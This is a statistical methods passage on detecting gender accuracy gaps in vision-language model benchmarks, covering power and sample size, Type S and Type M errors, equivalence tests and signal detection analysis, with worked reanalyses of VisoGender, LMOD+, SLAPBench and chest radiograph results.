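Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance test. Such a test calls a gap significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured gap varies around the true gap $\Delta$ with a spread of one standard error, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The test therefore reaches 80% power when the true gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Putting the standard error formula into that condition and solving for $n$, the number of images per gender, gives

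$$n = \frac{7.85 \times \left[p_M(1-p_M) + p_W(1-p_W)\right]}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is a fraction, so 5 points is 0.05, and 7.85 comes from squaring 2.80 before rounding it. Halving the gap quadruples the number of images needed. At about 90% accuracy, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 140 images per gender, a 5-point gap about 560, and a 2-point gap about 3,500.

The same formula gives the smallest gap that an existing split can detect with 80% power.

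| Images per gender | About 50% accuracy | About 90% accuracy | No errors on men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 23.8 points | 14.3 points | 11.2 points |
| 115 | 18.5 points | 11.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 1,065 | 6.1 points | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test, because the formula is inaccurate when errors are very rare. Even if a model never fails on men, it must fail on about 11% of women for a split of 69 images to have 80% power to detect the gap. A VisoGender comparison of this size can reveal a strong preference for one pronoun, but it will usually miss a gap of 5 percentage points.

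### Unequal splits

Many datasets contain more images of one gender than the other. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this case. With $n$ images in total, a share $s$ of them showing men, and score variances $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$, it is

$$n = \frac{7.85}{(\Delta - \Delta_0)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_M^2}{s} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{1-s}\right)$$

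The tolerance $\Delta_0$ is the largest gap that the auditor would accept. It can be zero, or the auditor can base it on whatever the model would replace, such as current medical practice. A tolerance above zero increases the number of images needed. At 90% accuracy, showing that a true 5-point gap exceeds a 2-point tolerance takes about 1,600 images per gender, because the test has to detect a difference of only 3 points. The formula is also slightly conservative, because Singh and colleagues use the two-sided value of 1.96 for a one-sided test. The one-sided value of 1.645 would cut the requirement by about a fifth.

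When the two variances are equal, the smaller split contributes more of the uncertainty in the measured gap. A test set with 1,000 men and 100 women is about as informative as a balanced one with 182 of each. Adding 100 more men raises that figure only to 183, while adding 100 women raises it to 333. With only 100 women, no number of additional men can make the test set more informative than a balanced one with 200 of each.

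Discarding images to balance a test set therefore increases the smallest gap it can detect. If Xiang and colleagues had kept the 58 photographs of men they dropped from DCI, the smallest detectable gap at 90% accuracy would have been about 10.0 points instead of 10.9.

Singh and colleagues show that an audit needs the fewest images when each group's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. If accuracy is 95% on men and 80% on women, about 65% of the images should show women. In this example, that split needs about 133 images in total, only slightly fewer than the 145 needed with equal groups, and the auditor needs a pilot study or an earlier audit to know the accuracies in advance.

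### Significant gaps in small splits

A small split sometimes produces a significant result even when the true gap is well below the smallest detectable gap. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe two ways such results mislead. A sign error (Type S) is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. A magnitude error (Type M) is a significant estimate that exaggerates the true effect. They measure this exaggeration as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

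The next table applies their definitions to 115 images per gender at 90% accuracy, where the standard error is about 4 points.

| True gap | In standard errors | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 points | 2.8 | 80% | about 1 in a million | 1.1 times |
| 7.9 points | 2 | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 times |
| 4.0 points | 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 times |
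| 2.0 points | 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |

With this split, a measured gap is significant only if it exceeds 7.8 points, so any significant estimate overstates a true 2-point gap by a factor of at least 3.9.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for the others (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would overstate the difference eightfold on average. Gelman and Carlin stress that the effect size assumed in a power calculation must come from outside the study, because a significant estimate from a small study is probably too large.

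For captioning, COCOBias can supply an outside estimate of the gap's size. The largest gap Xiang and colleagues found on its 1,065 images per gender was 1.7 points. On DCI, with 119 images per gender, the smallest gap that can be statistically significant is 5.0 points (six errors against none). If true gaps on DCI are no larger than those on COCOBias, any significant gap measured on DCI would be at least about three times the true one.

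### The case for testing against a minimum effect

Lakens et al. (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these error rates help little in designing studies or interpreting their results. They see sign errors as a response to the complaint that an effect of exactly zero is often implausible, so rejecting it proves little. They prefer to address this complaint by testing against a minimum effect. An evaluator who chose a minimum of 2 points would claim a disparity only if the data ruled out every gap between −2 and +2. Phi-3.5-vision's VisualCoT gap is −6.4 points, with a widest possible interval of −10.7 to −2.2, so it just passes that test but would fail with a minimum of 3.

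To address exaggerated effect estimates, Lakens et al. prefer to report either the critical effect size, which is the smallest measured effect that would be significant, or an estimate corrected for selection. They would use sign and magnitude errors only for teaching and in the discussion sections of studies that did not follow good practice.

Lakens (2025), the lead author, had been blunter in the blog post *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, calling sign errors "conceptually incoherent" and arguing that their probabilities only restate either the false positive rate of a directional test or the false discovery rate. Replication Index's *Gelman’s Type-S Error* (2026) describes the directional reading, in which researchers who run a two-sided test and then report the sign are in practice running two one-sided tests.

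Part of this dispute comes from using different denominators. In the 2-point example, only 0.7% of all tests produce a significant gap in the wrong direction, and a two-sided 5% test keeps that share below 2.5% whatever the true gap is. Among significant results alone, the share is 9%, and it approaches 50% as the true gap approaches zero. Someone designing a test can rely on the 2.5% limit, but readers of a literature that mostly publishes significant gaps need the share among significant results, which is useful even if it is just a renamed false discovery rate.

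A minimum-effect test reduces false claims, but the gaps that pass it are still exaggerated. With a 2-point minimum in the same example, wrong-direction claims fall from 0.7% to 0.15% of tests. But a measured gap must now exceed 9.8 points to pass, so the few that do are nearly five times too large. The critical effect size is the more practical of the two proposals for small benchmarks. It requires no guess about the true gap, and a reader who sees that the smallest significant gap was 7.8 points and the reported gap was 9 can tell that a much smaller estimate would not have been significant. Gelman and Carlin's calculation adds information only when there is good outside evidence about the true gap, as COCOBias provides for captions.

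### "No significant difference" and equivalence tests

With 115 images per gender and 90% accuracy, a test has only a 24% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. About three times in four, the result will be "no significant difference".

*LMOD+* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eye images, used chi-square tests to compare accuracy on male and female patients. One task was to detect drusen, deposits in the eye that can be an early sign of macular degeneration. InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO was right on 65.1% of the images from men and 68.6% of those from women (p = 0.33). The published figures are consistent with 271 correct out of 416 for men and 284 out of 414 for women. At that accuracy and sample size, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about 9 points, well above the 3.5 points observed.

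An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a gap large enough to matter. The evaluator first sets the smallest gap that would matter, say 5 points, and then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is −5 or lower in one test, and +5 or higher in the other. The evaluator claims equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

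For the drusen result:

- The gap is −3.5 points, with a standard error of 3.3.
- The 90% interval is −3.5 ± 1.645 × 3.3, or −8.8 to +1.9.
- The upper test rejects a gap of +5 or more (p = 0.005).
- The lower test does not reject a gap of −5 or less (p = 0.32).

The result is inconclusive, because the data rule out neither a zero gap nor an 8-point disadvantage for men. Even a measured gap of zero would not have ruled out a 5-point gap, since the interval extends 5.4 points to each side. If the true gap were zero, an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gap would require about 1,500 images per sex. At 90% accuracy, where scores vary less, about 620 per sex would be enough, but ruling out a 2-point gap would require about 3,900.

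Other rows of the same table are more informative. The width of the intervals implies that Qwen-7B answered about 1,800 drusen images per sex. Its gap of −1.9 points has a 90% interval of roughly −4.6 to +0.8, so it passes the 5-point equivalence test. Its p-value of 0.24 is lower than InternVL's 0.33, so treating a high p-value as a sign of fairness would rank the two results in the wrong order.

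The highest p-values in *LMOD+* are the least informative. For drusen, 13 of the 22 models have exactly 50% accuracy on both sexes and a p-value of 1. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are either 0.667 or 0 for both sexes. Half of the test images show the disease, so these scores mean that the model answered "yes" to every image or "no" to every image. Such a model would have a gap of zero on any test set balanced this way. The same is true of 16 of the 22 models on the other task, detecting an enlarged cup-to-disc ratio (a sign of glaucoma).

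Qin and colleagues conclude that the models show no substantial or systematic disparities by age or gender, but they advise caution because most of the models perform poorly overall. That caution is justified, and the conclusion is too strong for the sex comparisons. Most of these models did not distinguish healthy eyes from diseased ones at all, and several of the others gave answers for too few images to rule out a 5-point gap.

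### People, not pairs

A test set can also look larger than it is when many of its items come from the same people. *SLAPBench* (Pyakurel and Murshed, 2026) asks models whether two four-finger prints came from the same person. Its 7,832 pairs of prints come from only 88 people, 35 men and 53 women. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity score than a non-matching one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.945 on men and 0.960 on women, a gap of −1.5 points. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.810 and 0.854, a gap of −4.4 points.

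Neither of these two gaps is distinguishable from zero. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula, a common approximation, gives standard errors of about 2.3 and 3.9 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats every pair as independent although each person appears in dozens of pairs.

Pyakurel and Murshed warn against reading too much into Gemma's results for Black participants, where an AUC of 0.968 comes from 272 non-matching pairs but only 17 people. Their warning applies almost as strongly to results from 35 men. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that disparities are larger in weaker models. Chance alone would produce some of that pattern, because the standard error of an AUC grows as performance falls. A perfect model shows no gap, as with Qwen3-VL-8B, which had an AUC of 1.000 in every group.

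### The burden of proof

Requiring a gap to be statistically significant before anyone can call it bias favors developers whose test sets include few people from the affected group. In the full one-person VisoGender set, which has five images per gender in each occupation, the gap for a single occupation must reach 80 percentage points before Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the group size below which a test has no power. If a system refuses 90% of the population, the paper's test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are refused.

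In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the choice of null hypothesis. They ask whether a model reaches a required accuracy for every group, rather than whether the groups are equal. The "optimist's" test presumes that the model meets the requirement, and fails it only if the upper end of at least one group's interval is below the required accuracy. The "pessimist's" test presumes that the model falls short, and passes it only if the lower end of every group's interval is above the required accuracy.

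Suppose the requirement is 85% accuracy and a model is right on 80% of the images of women. The 90% interval is 72% to 88% with 69 images and 78% to 82% with 1,065. The optimist's test requires only the top of the interval to reach 85%, so the model passes with 69 images and fails with 1,065, which gives its developer an incentive to test fewer images. The pessimist's test requires the bottom of the interval to reach 85%, so the model fails in both cases, but more images raise the accuracy that the developer can demonstrate from 72% to 78%.

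Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this incentive in standard fairness datasets and found that the optimist's measure generally rose with more data. But they also trained the models on the additional data, which improved the models. Adding test images does not improve a finished model, so their experiment is weak evidence about benchmarks.

The pessimist's test can fail a good model because a group is rare, and Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from a modest list of attributes that matter in Europe. The test could also tempt developers to leave small groups out of their reports. Kearns and colleagues propose instead multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less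 than 1% of the population and still count as fair.

### Comparing the remedies

Every gap should be reported with an interval, which is the easiest remedy. Ferrara and colleagues compared an interval-based test with a fixed rule that flags any difference in favourable decisions above 10 points, using 20 random divisions of the same data. For one small group in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by US defendants, the fixed rule flagged a violation in about half of the divisions, while the interval-based test never did. In a large group from a census dataset, the test detected a disparity that the fixed rule missed. The test's consistency in the small group partly reflects low power, because a test that can hardly ever detect a disparity will give the same result every time. Readers can see this from the interval, but only if they look at its ends as well as at whether it includes zero.

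Collecting more images is the only remedy that reduces the uncertainty, and it helps most when the new images show the less represented gender. It may be impractical for small groups, and it raises privacy concerns. Shifting the burden of proof determines which conclusion to draw when the evidence is inconclusive, but it adds no information. Singh and colleagues suggest that external auditors test for unfairness, while developers auditing their own models may prefer to reverse the hypotheses so that they can conclude the model is fair.

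More generally, whoever makes a claim should have to rule out the alternative. A critic who calls a model biased should show that the gap is larger than zero, or than an agreed minimum, and a developer who calls it fair should show that the gap is smaller than the smallest gap of interest. On the drusen images, with a 5-point margin, neither could support their claim about InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO, and a developer who wanted to advertise it as equally accurate for both sexes would need more images.

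## Why the gap changes sign between models and tasks

Tests of several models on several tasks usually find some gaps in favour of men and others in favour of women. The sign can change by chance or because the models have different response tendencies. A model that tends to answer "his" and one that tends to answer "her" will have opposite gaps even if both process the images equally well. The remaining possibility is that the models really differ in how well they process images of men and images of women.

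### How often chance reverses the sign

If neither of two models has a true gap, each measured gap is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the measurements are also independent, as they are when the models are tested on different images, the signs differ half the time.

Models tested on the same images usually have correlated gaps, because a dark or blurred photograph is hard for all of them. If the correlation between two measured gaps is $r$, and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then

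$$P(\text{signs disagree}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from representing the two gaps with a random point in a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The point's positions along two lines through the origin stand for the gaps, each divided by its standard error, and the cosine of the angle between the lines is the correlation $r$. The signs disagree when the point lies in one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. Together the wedges cover $2\arccos(r)$ of the full $2\pi$ radians, so the probability of disagreement is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. This is one half when $r = 0$ (an angle of 90 degrees) and one third when $r = 0.5$ (60 degrees).

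A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for text. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the difference between two models' scores on a question varies about as much as one model's score does. If both models' scores have variance $v$ and correlation $r$, their difference has variance $2v(1-r)$, which equals $v$ only when $r$ is 0.5. The two models' gender gaps also have correlation $r$ if $r$ is the same on images of men and images of women.

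Mixed signs become the normal result as the number of models grows. If no model has a true gap and every pair of gaps has a correlation of 0.5, all $n$ gaps share a sign with probability $2/(n+1)$. For six models, that probability is 29%, so their gaps would have mixed signs 71% of the time. For three models, it is 50%, so agreement among three models on the same images is also weak evidence of a true gap.

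In a small split, a small true gap does little to keep the sign of the measured gap consistent. If the true gap is 2 points and the standard error is 3.9 points, as it is with 119 images per gender at 90% accuracy, the measured gap is positive 70% of the time. Two independent measurements then disagree in sign with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 42%. With 1,065 images per gender, the standard error is 1.3 points and the signs disagree only 12% of the time.

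### Testing the difference between two gaps

To show that two models have different gender gaps, an evaluator has to test the difference between the gaps. Testing each gap separately and finding that only one is significant is not enough. With a standard error of 3.9 points, a gap of 8 points is significant and a gap of 7 is not, although the two are nearly identical. Opposite signs are not enough either, since gaps of +1 and −1 could easily be two measurements of the same underlying gap.

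If both models saw the same images, the calculation starts with each image. Let $d_i$ be model A's score on image $i$ minus model B's score. The average of $d$ over the men minus its average over the women is exactly A's gap minus B's gap, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_M(d)}{n_M} + \frac{\text{Var}_W(d)}{n_W}}$$

For right-or-wrong answers, $d$ is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose there are 115 images per gender. On men, A alone is right 12 times and B alone 4 times. On women, A alone is right 5 times and B alone 11 times. The average of $d$ is +7.0 points for men and −5.2 points for women, so the two models' gender gaps differ by 12.2 points. The standard error is 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 21.7 points. A permutation test also works, as long as the evaluator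 shuffles the gender labels among images and keeps both models' answers to each image together.

Published papers rarely include answers to individual images. A reader can still combine the standard errors of the two gaps with the unpaired formula that Miller gives for comparing models:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

The unpaired formula usually overstates the uncertainty when comparing two models on the same images, because it ignores the correlation between their scores. It is the right formula for comparing one model's scores on two sets of different images, since those scores can't be paired.

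### VisoGender's results from 2023

The models that Hall and colleagues tested on VisoGender in 2023 are now of historical interest, but their results include both real and merely apparent sign changes. SLIP and DeCLIP are CLIP-type models, while BLIP-2 writes captions. The intervals below use the standard formula, with 115 images per gender where the image shows one person and 230 where it shows two.

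| Model | People in the image | Average accuracy | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | one | 92% | −14 | −21 to −7 |
| SLIP | one | 77% | +14 | +3 to +25 |
| DeCLIP | one | 87% | +6 | −3 to +15 |
| BLIP-2 | one | 92% | −9 | −16 to −2 |
| BLIP-2 | two | 76% | +7 | −1 to +15 |

The gender gaps of CLIP and SLIP differ by 28 points, with an unpaired standard error of 6.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation. DeCLIP's gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it differs from CLIP's by 20 points, with a standard error of 5.6. There is no detectable difference between DeCLIP's gap and SLIP's.

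BLIP-2's gap changes from −9 points on images of one person to +7 on images of two. The two-person gap is compatible with zero, but the 16-point change has a standard error of 5.3 and a confidence interval of 6 to 26. The evidence that the gap moved towards men is therefore stronger than the evidence that BLIP-2 does better on men in two-person images.

Hall and colleagues checked the stability of their results by repeatedly drawing subsets of the images. They report that when they kept one image in five, CLIP's one-person gap averaged −13.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, and they conclude that the dataset is large enough. But one image in five leaves only 23 per gender, so the gap moves in steps of 4.3 points, and values that average −13.9 must have a standard deviation of at least 1.7. The reported mean and standard deviation therefore can't both be right for subsets of that size,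 though they might come from runs that dropped one image in five. In any case, subsets of the same 230 photographs cannot show how much the gap would change with new ones.

Their summary of the signs is also too simple. They write that CLIP-type models are more accurate on "her" and BLIP models on "his", but on one-person images, SLIP, DeCLIP and a similar model called FILIP all have positive gaps, and BLIP-2 has a negative one.

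Hall and colleagues found another reversal between tasks. CLIP resolves pronouns better for women, but when it ranks photographs against a neutral caption such as "the doctor and their patient", men make up about 58% of its top ten. CLIP scores 0.16 on the measure of this imbalance, which had a standard deviation of 0.05 across 3,000 random relabellings of the images, so the preference is probably not chance. The two results are compatible because a model can correctly match "her" to a photograph of a female doctor and still score photographs of male doctors as closer to "doctor".

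### How a response tendency produces a gap

A model that gives the same pronoun for every photograph has a gap of +100 or −100 points, depending on the pronoun. Two of the 2023 models showed a milder version of this on VisoGender's hardest images, which show a man and a woman together. FILIP averaged 50% accuracy with a gap of +37 points, and the captioning model GIT averaged 48% with a gap of −47. These figures imply that FILIP chose "his" about 68% of the time whether the professional was a man or a woman, and that GIT chose it about 25% of the time for men and 29% for women. Neither model could tell which of the two people the pronoun referred to, even though their gaps were large and opposite.

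Most models fall between guessing and perfect recognition, and signal detection theory describes them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In a pronoun test, the evidence is how male the person looks to the model, and the model answers "his" above the threshold. The simplest version assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for images of men and another for images of women, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their centres is the sensitivity, $d'$, which measures discrimination. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion, $c$, which measures response tendency. A negative $c$ means that the model says "his" readily. The accuracies are then

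$$p_M = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad p_W = \Phi(d'/2 + c)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

With a sensitivity of 2 and the threshold at the midpoint, accuracy is 84% on both genders. If the threshold moves by 0.5 towards "his", accuracy becomes 93% on men and 69% on women, a gap of +24 points. If it moves by 0.5 the other way, the gap is −24 points. Sensitivity is 2 in all three cases. Either shift lowers average accuracy only from 84% to 81%, so the change would be hard to see in an overall score.

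The same threshold produces a larger gap when the task is harder. In the next table, the threshold stays 0.5 towards "his" while the sensitivity varies.

| Sensitivity | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | +38 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | +34 |
| 2 | 93% | 69% | +24 |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | +14 |
| 4 | 99% | 93% | +6 |

This may be why Hall and colleagues found larger gaps on harder images. It also means that a model with a small gap on easy photographs may still have a response tendency.

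An evaluator can work backwards from two published accuracies. With $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$,

$$d' = z(p_M) + z(p_W), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(p_W) - z(p_M)\right]$$

The formulas fail at 100% accuracy, where $z$ is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. MiniCPM-o and Phi-3.5-vision have opposite gaps on one-person VisoGender images. With the correction, their sensitivities are similar (3.0 and 3.5), but their thresholds have opposite signs (−0.9 and +0.7). CLIP and SLIP differ in both measures. CLIP has a sensitivity of 3.4 and a threshold of +0.6, while SLIP has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a threshold of −0.2.

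A threshold can't explain some results. On images of a man and a woman together, CLIP chose "his" for about 18% of male professionals and 46% of female ones, so its sensitivity is negative. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found negative sensitivity in language models asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and points out that a tendency towards one answer shifts the threshold for every item alike and cannot push sensitivity below zero. The evidence the model uses must therefore favour the wrong answer. CLIP may be reacting to the other person in the picture instead of the professional.

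When gender is the answer, the formulas calculate two parameters from two accuracies, so they always fit and always attribute the gap to the threshold, even when it has another cause. Suppose women's photographs are more varied, so the evidence has a standard deviation of 2 for women and 1 for men, with means of −1 and +1. A model with its threshold at zero would score 69% on women and 84% on men. The formulas would report a leaning towards "his" ($c = -0.25$), although the cause is that women are harder for this model to recognise. An evaluator who has the model's probabilities for "his" and "her" can check for this by calculating the "his" rates at many thresholds and plotting $z$ of the rate for men against $z$ of the rate for women. The slope is 1 if the spreads are equal, and would be 2 in this example.

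### When the image does not show gender

Images that hide the person's gender show the response tendency more directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open models on generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, with 60 images per occupation. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always answered without mentioning gender. When made to guess male or female, all four called every firefighter male and 88% to 97% of hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation that every model labeled female.

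These answer rates don't measure accuracy gaps, but they show which answer a model favors when the image gives too little evidence. That tendency would produce a larger accuracy gap on a benchmark with more blurred or distant figures.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared each model's internal representation of small image patches with its representations of words such as "father" and "mother". For some occupations, including babysitter, the image representations were more strongly associated with female words, but the model's answer was male. On average, male associations grew stronger through the layers, while female ones peaked partway and then weakened. This suggests that the tendency arises partly when the model turns its representation into an answer. However, the measure is indirect, since an association with the word "mother" is not a judgement that the person is a woman. Its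 correlation with a separately trained gender classifier was only 0.52.

### Whether a response tendency counts as bias

A leaning towards "his" is not evidence that a model extracts less visual information from images of women. In the example with a sensitivity of 2, moving the threshold back to the midpoint removes the gap and raises average accuracy, without any new training on images of women.

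The leaning can even be optimal when the only goal is overall accuracy. If the log of the ratio of men to women is $L$, the threshold that minimises total errors is $-L/d'$. With a sensitivity of 2, a threshold of −0.5 is optimal when 73% of the people are men. In that population, this threshold raises overall accuracy from 84% to 87%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of men and women, the same model would show a 24-point gap.

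But that improvement comes with more errors on women. The model misgenders 31% of them, compared with 16% if the threshold is at the midpoint, because knowing that most engineers are men doesn't help it identify a female engineer. BLIP-2 may have a threshold of this kind. On images of a man and a woman together, its accuracy on male professionals rose with men's share of the occupation in the US workforce (correlation 0.42), while its accuracy on female professionals fell (−0.53). This is weak evidence at best, since there were only 23 occupations and several such correlations to choose from.

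The disagreement is mostly about what "bias" means. A stable tendency to favor one answer counts as bias if the word means that the model makes more errors for one gender, whatever the cause. It doesn't count if bias means that the model perceives one gender less well, and the accuracy gap alone can't show whether the model does. The distinction affects which other tasks should show a gap, since a tendency to answer "his" should not carry over to questions unrelated to gender. It also affects how to fix the gap, since better training images may do little to correct a misplaced decision threshold, while rewording the prompt may change the tendency.

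### Separating discrimination from threshold on chest radiographs

When the right answer is not the person's gender, an evaluator can compare a model's sensitivity and threshold between genders. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) made this comparison by patient sex for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They built three sets of 1,500 radiographs, one each for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). Each set has 375 images for every combination of sex and label.

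The models had to answer "present" or "absent" and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Haupt and colleagues used the confidence to compute the AUC, which measures how well it separates diseased from healthy images across all thresholds. They used the answers to compute sensitivity, the share of diseased images that the model marked "present", and specificity, the share of healthy images that it marked "absent". The gaps below are in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

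| Finding and model | Sensitivity / specificity | AUC gap | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, GPT-5.4 | 29% / 98% | +1.3 (−2.4 to +5.1) | +2.1 (−4.4 to +8.7) | −1.3 (−3.4 to +0.7) |
| Cardiomegaly, Opus 4.5 | 65% / 73% | +2.7 (−1.9 to +7.7) | +2.7 (−4.5 to +8.9) | +3.2 (−2.9 to +9.4) |
| Cardiomegaly, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 45% | +3.0 (−1.5 to +7.7) | −0.3 (−4.5 to +3.5) | +8.8 (+1.5 to +16.2) |
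| Edema, GPT-5.4 | 4% / 99.7% | +3.1 (−0.6 to +6.7) | +2.1 (−0.8 to +5.1) | +0.5 (0.0 to +1.4) |
| Edema, Opus 4.5 | 88% / 46% | +4.5 (−0.3 to +8.9) | +1.3 (−3.5 to +5.8) | +7.5 (+0.4 to +14.7) |
| Edema, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 24% | +0.7 (−4.0 to +5.1) | −1.1 (−3.4 to +1.1) | +4.5 (−1.6 to +11.0) |
| Effusion, GPT-5.4 | 42% / 98% | −1.1 (−4.5 to +2.2) | −3.2 (−10.0 to +3.3) | −1.6 (−3.7 to +0.4) |
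| Effusion, Opus 4.5 | 40% / 86% | −0.2 (−5.3 to +5.0) | +0.3 (−7.0 to +7.1) | +0.8 (−4.3 to +5.8) |
| Effusion, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% / 80% | −2.2 (−6.8 to +2.3) | −3.5 (−9.9 to +3.0) | +0.3 (−5.0 to +5.7) |

The models have very different thresholds for answering "present". For edema, GPT-5.4 had the best AUC of the three (0.836) but answered "present" for only 4% of diseased images. Its accuracy was therefore about 52%, close to chance, and its accuracy gap was only +1.3 points. As with models that give every image the same answer, that small gap is a poor measure of how well GPT-5.4 distinguishes healthy from diseased lungs in each sex.

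Because there are equal numbers of healthy and diseased images, these thresholds don't create gaps on their own. Suppose instead that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had edema, and that each model kept the sensitivity and specificity in the table for both sexes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answers "present" too often, would be right on 68% of the men and 53% of the women, a gap of about +15 points. GPT-5.4, which answers "absent" too often, would have a gap of −19 points. The gaps would have opposite signs even though neither model treated men and women differently.

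In the balanced data, the interval for every AUC gap includes zero. The clearest sex differences are in specificity. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced more false alarms for women than for men on cardiomegaly, and Opus 4.5 did the same on edema. The interval for GPT-5.4's specificity gap on edema ends at zero, but that gap comes from two false alarms among 375 women and none among 375 men.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that sex disparities may appear more in threshold-dependent measures than in overall discrimination. Their data do not settle this, because lower specificity for women can come from a lower threshold for answering "present", poorer discrimination, or both. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on cardiomegaly, signal detection analysis gives a $d'$ of 1.35 for men and 1.14 for women, a difference of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.16. The thresholds differ by 0.12 with a standard error of 0.08. Either difference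 could explain the lower specificity, and neither is significant alone. For Opus 4.5 on edema, $d'$ differs by 0.26 and the threshold by only 0.06, which is weak evidence for a difference in discrimination.

The consistent signs of the AUC gaps are weak evidence of a real pattern. All six gaps for cardiomegaly and edema favour men, and all three for effusion favour women. But if the models' gaps have a correlation of about 0.5, three models would agree in sign on any one finding half the time by chance. The reversal is not established for any single model either. The largest change in the gap between findings is 4.2 points for GPT-5.4 (standard error about 2.5), 4.7 for Opus 4.5 (about 3.5) and 5.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 3.3). These standard errors treat the image sets as independent, which is only approximately true because the cardiomegaly and effusion sets share their healthy images.

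### Evidence of real differences between models

The gender gaps of CLIP and SLIP on VisoGender differ by more than chance explains, and training data may be part of the reason. Hall and colleagues tested two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, with the same type of image encoder. The one-person gap was −7 points for the version trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs and −27 points for the one trained on 400 million. The 20-point difference has an unpaired standard error of 5.2 points.

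On one-person images, the sign of the gap also varies with the training data. SLIP, DeCLIP and FILIP were trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and have positive gaps. CLIP and both versions of OpenCLIP were trained on other collections and have negative gaps. Two groups of three would separate this completely by chance one time in ten. The YFCC models are also much weaker at recognising everyday objects, so the pattern could reflect ability instead of data. The pattern also doesn't hold on two-person images, where DeCLIP's gap is −17.

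Studies of models' internal workings have not yet explained such differences. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", and asked them again with the gender word swapped. They replaced one layer's activity with its activity under the other wording to measure how much of the change in the answer depended on that layer. On *FACET*, the layers that process the image accounted for about 35% of the change in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 44% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but almost none in InstructBLIP-7B.

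Those numbers are hard to interpret as differences in how models process images of men and women. In the LLaVA models, the image encoder does not receive the question, so changing a word in the question should not affect the encoder's activity, and its share should be zero. InstructBLIP's pattern also reversed when the question did not mention an occupation. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the patterns depend on the prompt and are not fixed properties of an architecture. They measured how much a gender word changed the answers, and that effect could be large even in a model that is equally accurate on men and women.

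## Why the gap changes with the prompt

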